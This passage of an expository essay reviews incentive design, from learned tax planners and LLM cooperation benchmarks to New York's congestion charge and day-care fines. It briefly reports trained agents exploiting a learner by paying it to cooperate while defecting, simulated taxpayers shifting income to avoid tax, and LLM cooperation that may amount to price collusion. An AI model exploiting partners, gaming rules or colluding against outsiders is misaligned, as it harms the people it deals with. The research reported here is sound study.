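Over 20 runs, agents of this kind came close to the best total of 9. When there were three agents and two had to pull the lever, they came close to the best total of 8. In a harder game called Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned almost as much as agents trained to maximise the joint total.

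The payment rules were less reliable once the partner's behavior had stabilized. Late in training, the apple picker began to reward shots from the cleaning beam that missed the waste, probably because its partner no longer missed and the apple picker had no recent misses to learn from.

An agent that designs incentives for its own benefit can also use them against others. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two agents trained by Yang and colleagues learned to cooperate with each other, for a joint score of about −2. When one of these agents played an ordinary learner instead, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself, and the joint score fell to about −3. The learner could not refuse the rewards.

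### A planner that learns to set taxes

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a tax-setting planner alongside the taxpayers. Four or ten agents move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, which earn some agents more than others. An agent with C coins who has done L units of work has utility

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where η controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. It maximises either average utility, with more weight on agents with low incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity.

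Training the agents and the planner at the same time is unstable, because each change in the taxes changes which actions are best for the agents. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the taxes and the penalty for working, and trained the agents under random tax rates before the planner started to learn.

They compared the result with no tax, with a simplified US federal schedule, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For a given income, his formula sets the marginal rate at

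(1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e),

where G is the value society places on extra money for people above that income, a describes how quickly the number of high earners thins out, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly income responds to tax. In a one-step economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same taxes. In the house-building economy, it beat the formula by 8% on the first welfare measure and 12% on the second with four agents, and by 2% and 8.6% with ten.

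The formula did worse because it treats each person's response to tax as independent. A high rate on the best builder led that agent to buy less wood and stone, so poorer agents also lost income, although the rate did not apply to them. A standard regression put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If G = 0.5 and a = 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 22%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 8%. Zheng and colleagues used the better value in their comparison, so the planner outperformed the formula at its best.

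The agents also learned to avoid tax. The planner's rates were highest in the middle of the income range, so agents could pay less by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. For example, suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins and nothing above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 50. The planner's gains already account for this avoidance.

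An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), includes an experiment with human participants. The learned tax in that experiment did about as well as the Saez formula on the balance of equality and productivity, and better on the weighted-utility measure.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen welfare measure and on taxpayers being unable to respond in ways the model leaves out. Zheng and colleagues' results give some support to the first objection, since the US schedule always did worse than the Saez formula on weighted utility but often did better on equality times productivity. The second objection is also hard to dismiss, because a simulated builder cannot emigrate or hide income. Zheng and colleagues write that the results are not ready for use in real policy.

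*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained agents with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which played both the planner and 100 workers with different occupations and opinions. The model learned only from records of past results in its prompt. The planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% compared with US federal rates, while a Saez schedule tuned by trial and error raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule did better in both of the paper's main comparisons, despite the abstract's claim of an improvement on Saez.

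This is weak evidence about how language models respond to taxes. The prompts told workers which way to adjust. For instance, if cutting their hours had lowered their utility, the prompt told them they were working too little. In the test with the 93% gain, workers also lost utility whenever the language model judged that they would dislike their taxes, and a single badly set bracket could halve a worker's utility. Part of the gain may therefore come from taxes that suited the workers' scripted opinions.

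The planner did better when it gave workers time to adapt before changing the taxes again. A planner that changed the taxes every 8 steps reached 62% of the best welfare, while one that changed them every 128 steps reached 90%. Workers took about 120 steps to adapt, and waiting longer than 128 steps brought no further gain.

### Six language models and four dilemmas

In these tax experiments, the planner could impose its rates. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested arrangements that the agents have to design and accept themselves. The experiments used six language models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

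- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.
- **Public goods.** Three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both players receive the lower one, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other.
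- **Trust.** One player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The prompts gave the actions neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own points. With no further arrangement, the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one arrangement at a time. Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, partners changed every round, but each player saw the new partner's recent record. A second version of reputation also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

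A *mediator* here is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it. Each model proposed a rule for what the mediator would do, depending on how many players delegated. The models voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each model then chose whether to delegate or act for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does, so delegating is never worse than acting alone. If the mediator always cooperates, a player who acts alone can exploit one who delegates by defecting and taking 3 points.

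The models proposed and voted on *contracts* in the same way. A contract attaches to each action a payment to or from the other players, so the payments sum to zero. It takes effect only if everyone signs. For example, a contract could make a defector in the prisoner's dilemma pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating then yields 2 points and defecting yields 1, whatever the other player does. The payment equals the harm a defector does to the other player, like a marginal-cost toll paid to the person harmed.

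The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
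| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows what would happen if people gradually switched to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues calculated this from the recorded payoffs, without any further learning by the models. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and at each of 1,000 steps the shares shift toward the models that do best against the current mix. If one model earns half a point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 5% per step, or about 150-fold over 100 steps if the advantage lasts.

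Without an arrangement to support cooperation, selection drives out models that sometimes cooperate, but under repetition, mediators or contracts it drives out models that fail to cooperate when doing so would benefit them. This calculation cannot be done for reputation, because it requires a payoff for each match-up and partners keep changing.

### Why the results differed so much

In theory, the arrangements should have done about equally well. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts, sufficiently long repetition and reputation with the full record can each sustain as an equilibrium any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. They prove a slightly weaker version for reputation based only on the partner's own record. In the prisoner's dilemma with repetition, for example, a player who defects gains 1 point but can expect to lose about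 2 if the other player responds by defecting for the three rounds that stay on record.

But an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a best response only if the other players follow the equilibrium too, and in a mixed group some don't. Repetition did worst in the public goods game, where a player can punish a defector only by withholding a contribution, which also hurts the third player. A good contract requires less trust because it can make cooperation the better choice whatever the others do. The contracts the models proposed for the public goods game did this 94% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts. The gap disappears after selection has removed most of the weaker players.

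In the trust game, contracts did worse than both repetition and mediators, and most models' proposals made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues also tried a stag hunt, in which the good outcome is already an equilibrium. The average score out of 5 was 3.7 with no arrangement, 4.3 with contracts, 4.8 with repetition and about 4.9 with either form of reputation. When agents only need to coordinate, seeing what others have done may help more than an elaborate payment scheme.

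Reputation failed in a way the theory does not predict. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also did worse with the longer record in all four dilemmas, even though a player needs it to tell a partner who defected to punish someone from one who defected for gain.

The bad equilibria also remain, because if everyone expects the others to defect and reject any contract, nobody gains by doing otherwise. The models usually avoided this outcome, and in most settings at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Advice alone could not have helped them in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game. Defecting is always better for each player in those games, so a recommendation to cooperate violates the obedience constraint.

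The average score also doesn't show whether some agents lose. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that everyone gets when all defect, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. With only three trials per combination, these two figures are very uncertain, but payments between agents can clearly leave some of them worse off. People outside the game can lose too. Tewolde and colleagues present the traveller's dilemma as two sellers setting prices, so a perfect score means that both charge the highest price. They warn that such cooperation may be collusion.

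The games are also much easier than most real problems. They have two or three players and at most four actions, the prompts state every payoff, and the software enforces contracts for free. No player has private information to misreport. The prompts told the models to maximise points, so the results are weak evidence of how models with other instructions would behave.

### Larger simulated economies

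A tax can improve behaviour only if the agents respond to it. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which each agent was charged a share ρ of the expected harm from its interactions, ρ·(1 − p)·h, where h is the size of the harm and 1 − p its probability. The charge lowered the agents' payoffs but left the quality of their interactions unchanged, because the agents did not adapt. Raising a separate tax on transactions from zero to 30% sharply reduced welfare and made the interactions slightly more harmful.

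In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), by contrast, a tax on social costs kept both farming and fishing going in a simulated economy, and removing it left only one. Instructing language models to act in a balanced or altruistic way did not preserve both. This supports changing payoffs over appealing to good intentions, but the tax worked by shifting an equilibrium that the researchers computed, so the result doesn't show that language models would respond to the tax on their own.

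Language-model agents may not spend money as people do. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, let 100 language-model agents work, shop and run businesses in a simulated Nepalese town. They gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth. Thirteen simulated days later, those agents still held 96.7% of the money, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

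Business owners responded just as weakly to demand. With twelve times as many tourists, revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages hardly moved and owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices. Out of about 28,000 actions per run, agents changed a price about 18 times. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the menus partly explains this, and they did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would help. The agents also learned slowly from failure. They kept inviting one another to talk even though 94% to 97% of the invitations failed, mostly because the number of conversations was limited.

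A grant with no conditions rewards no particular action, so this was not a test of a tax or a subsidy. But a designer who planned to steer these agents with money would first have to find out whether they respond to it, and the answer might depend on the language model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced one model with another and kept everything else the same, median wealth fell by 23% and movement between wealth groups rose by 62%, so a tax tuned to the first model's behaviour could be badly wrong for the second.

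## Trials with drivers and other people

To measure how an incentive changed people's behavior, researchers have to estimate what those people would have done without it. They can't rerun a real city with a different tax, as they can a simulated town.

### New York's congestion charge

On 5 January 2025, New York became the first US city to charge drivers for entering its central business district. The zone covers Manhattan south of 60th Street, except for the highways along the rivers. Car drivers pay $9 a day at peak hours, which run from 5am to 9pm on weekdays, and $2.25 overnight. The peak charge for cars is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

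Weekday peak speeds in the zone averaged 8.2 miles per hour in the months before the charge and 9.7 in the two months after. The charge can't account for all of that 18% rise, because traffic also sped up in most other large cities that winter. To separate the charge's effect from this wider trend, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, use Google Maps data and *generalised synthetic control*. They fit a model to the months before the charge, then use speeds in five other cities (Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore) to predict how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the charge. The estimated effect is the gap between the predicted and actual speeds.

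They now estimate that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The first version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, had only two months of data after the charge began and estimated 15%. It also found that roads in the Bronx had become 2.5% slower, whereas data up to June 2025 showed that speeds there had risen. The method can't rule out that something else changed in New York alone at the same time.

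In theory, a toll on one zone could raise or lower traffic on the free roads around it, because some drivers will go around the zone and others will give up the trip, which reduces traffic on every road they would have used. In a survey before the charge began, 90% of economists expected less congestion inside the zone, but most were unsure about the roads just outside. Cook and colleagues cite studies of earlier schemes that found less traffic on free roads leading into central London and more on some free roads in Milan.

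In New York, traffic also sped up on roads outside the zone, especially those that many drivers had used to reach it. The draft slides *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* give daily figures for private cars. The times per trip below are calculated from the daily totals.

| | Trips that pay | Trips that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
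| Hours saved per day | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Average charge | $7.90 | 0 |
| Net gain to drivers, at $40 an hour | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

The average paying driver would have to value time at $169 an hour to benefit from the toll. This fits the two-road example, where the marginal-cost toll leaves no driver better off until the designer returns the revenue. But in New York, drivers who gain without paying account for 88% of the hours saved, and the example has no such drivers. If the toll is treated as a transfer, the total time saved is worth about $4.1 million a day, before subtracting the cost of collecting the toll and the loss to people who stopped driving into the zone.

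Most of this total comes from time savings too small for anyone to notice, with 12 seconds valued at exactly one 300th as much as an hour. Someone who thinks a few seconds are worth nothing would judge the charge much less favourably.

### A flat charge and what it misses

Unlike a marginal-cost toll, New York's toll doesn't depend on how much one more car slows the others. A car that enters the zone and parks at once pays as much as one that drives around all day, and a car already inside pays nothing for a trip there. The effect of one more car also varies greatly from road to road. Traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but Cook and colleagues found that speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, because traffic there had been at a level where removing a few cars makes a large difference.

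The charge also varies widely by type of vehicle. Taxis pay $0.75 per trip and ride-hailing cars $1.50, although a taxi trip probably causes as much congestion as a trip in a private car. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this makes the scheme relatively ineffective inside the zone, where private cars are a minority of the traffic.

The 11% shows that a crude toll can improve on no toll, but not how close traffic now is to the best outcome. Measuring that would require an estimate of the lowest possible social cost, like the one for Massachusetts. Cook and colleagues say that large gains are still possible on some roads but not on others. Even at 3am, average speeds in the zone were below 15 miles per hour.

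A toll can also lower travel times by keeping people at home. There is little sign of this in New York, where foot traffic and spending in the tolled zone hardly changed. Air quality hardly changed either.

Congestion pricing can also benefit people who are not choosing a route, such as ambulance patients. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, studied about 1.6 million ambulance call-outs. They compared the change in travel times just south of 60th Street, inside the zone, with the change just north of it. The comparison helps separate the effect of pricing from that of a fire department instruction to take patients to the nearest hospital, which would have shortened journeys on both sides of the street. Ambulance travel times in the zone fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or about 5% to 6%. If traffic just north of the boundary also sped up, as the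 results for the wider city suggest, the comparison understates the effect. A measure of social cost that counts only drivers' time would omit this benefit.

### An efficient toll in the laboratory

*A Route Choice Experiment With an Efficient Toll* (Hartman, 2007) tested a situation much closer to the theory. In each of ten sessions, 18 people (17 in one session) repeatedly chose between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 9 minutes plus one for each person on it. They lost 10 points per minute of travel and could exchange their remaining points for cash. They played 20 rounds without a toll, then 20 with a bridge toll of 60 points, which was equivalent to six minutes of travel, slightly above the exact optimum of 5.5 minutes.

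| | No toll | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted number on the bridge | 11 | 5 |
| Average number on the bridge | 10.88 | 5.65 |
| Average journey, in minutes | 20.20 | 18.51 |
| Excess over the shortest possible average | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with the shortest possible total | 2% | 48.5% |

The toll therefore removed about 90% of the avoidable travel time. Without the toll, players did slightly worse than if the bridge had been closed, because the number using the bridge kept fluctuating around the equilibrium. In one session, the players reached equilibrium in the third round, but eight of the 18 switched roads in the fourth.

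This supports the equilibrium as a prediction of the average, though not of what any one person will do. It also suggests that a toll can work even if people keep changing their choices. But the experiment counts both time and tolls in points, so everyone has the same price sensitivity, and it avoids one of the designer's main problems, which is that people's sensitivities differ.

### Route information and advice

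Hartman also describes an experiment by Reinhard Selten and others in which 18 people chose between a main road and a side road, both prone to congestion, for 200 rounds. In equilibrium, 12 of them would take the main road, and the average number who did was very close to that. In some sessions the players saw only their own travel time, while in others they also saw the time on the road they had not taken. The extra information hardly changed how often players used each road, but those who had it switched less. Players who switched more tended to earn less.

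In a laboratory experiment reported in *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2026), informing everyone about congestion made outcomes worse at first. Once people had adjusted, informing some or all of them was better than informing nobody. A designer who judged a new traffic app by its first weeks could therefore wrongly abandon it. Theorems about the equilibrium under a signalling scheme describe only the period after people have adjusted.

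Advice that asks drivers to make a sacrifice should not work at all if they are selfish, because it violates the obedience constraint. A small trial in the Dutch city of Enschede tested this in January and February 2017. For five weeks, an app sent 28 commuters route advice 15 minutes before they usually left for work. On two days a week it recommended a detour that would take them a few minutes longer but ease congestion for others. On the remaining days it recommended their usual route.

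Participants took the detour 31% of the times the app recommended it, and their usual route 88% of the times it recommended that. Those who took the detour mostly said they wanted to improve traffic. Of 13 people who explained why they refused, only three said the detour would take too long. Others disliked the route for different reasons, saw no heavy traffic to avoid, or doubted that their own choice would matter.

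Even partial compliance could help. Suppose everyone on the original two roads takes B, the designer asks half of them to take A, and 31% of those agree. The average journey falls from 60 minutes to 52, which is more than half of the possible saving. However, each volunteer's journey would take about nine minutes longer than a journey on B, whereas the detours in Enschede added at most seven minutes and came up only twice a week. The trial was also far too small to affect traffic, and some drivers may have taken the detour for their own reasons. When asked comparable hypothetical questions, people chose the detour 57% of the time, so surveys may overstate how public-spirited drivers are.

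### Fines for late parents

If people sometimes act out of consideration for others, a payment may weaken that motive. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at 4pm. Parents often came late, so a teacher had to stay with the children. In 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pick-ups for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six of the centres, chosen at random (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). Parents paid 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. After 12 weeks the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

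| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before (weeks 1–4) | Fine (weeks 5–16) | After (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The fine was also a reasonable price, since 10 shekels would have paid a babysitter for 30 to 40 minutes.

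For example, suppose a parent would pay 15 shekels to avoid the guilt of coming late. If a fine of 10 shekels removes the guilt, it deters her less than the guilt did, and only a fine above 15 shekels would deter her more. If the guilt doesn't return when the fine ends, she has neither to deter her from being late.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no guilt. The contract had not said what would happen to parents who were often late, and they may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their place. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it ended. The centres may also have moved from one equilibrium to another. A teacher who is already waiting for five children loses little by waiting for a sixth, so parents may be less careful to arrive on time when many others are late. The data don't show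 whether guilt or learning explains the result, but either one is a problem for the theory, which assumes that a charge changes only the cost of an action. Methods that test payments to learn what agents want also assume that the test leaves their preferences and expectations unchanged.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In 2005 comments quoted on the economics website Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the experiment at ten centres, kept records for each family, and allowed Rubinstein to call the managers (*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, 2005). Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

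A French town had the opposite result. From January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine fined parents who came late to its 32 after-school centres, and the monthly number of late pick-ups fell from about 159 to 96 (Deschamps and Pénin, *La construction d’une sanction*, 2014). Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by pointing to the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these differences from Haifa might explain the result, as might some unrelated change, because the study compared one year with the next in the same town. The parents did have a sense of duty that a fine could have weakened, since only about 0.6% of pick-ups were late before it, compared with almost 5% in Haifa.

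In a 2020 online survey, people who imagined themselves as day-care parents also said a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. The Enschede trial suggests that such answers are weaker evidence than behaviour.

The risk may be greatest for small payments. Gneezy and Rustichini also describe an experiment in which people received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some were promised nothing more, and others 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.1 shekels did worst, below even those promised nothing more. In the repair game a subsidy just above the threshold is enough, and steering works with a bonus that shrinks toward zero. With people, a designer who pays the smallest amount that works in theory could get less cooperation than if she had paid nothing.
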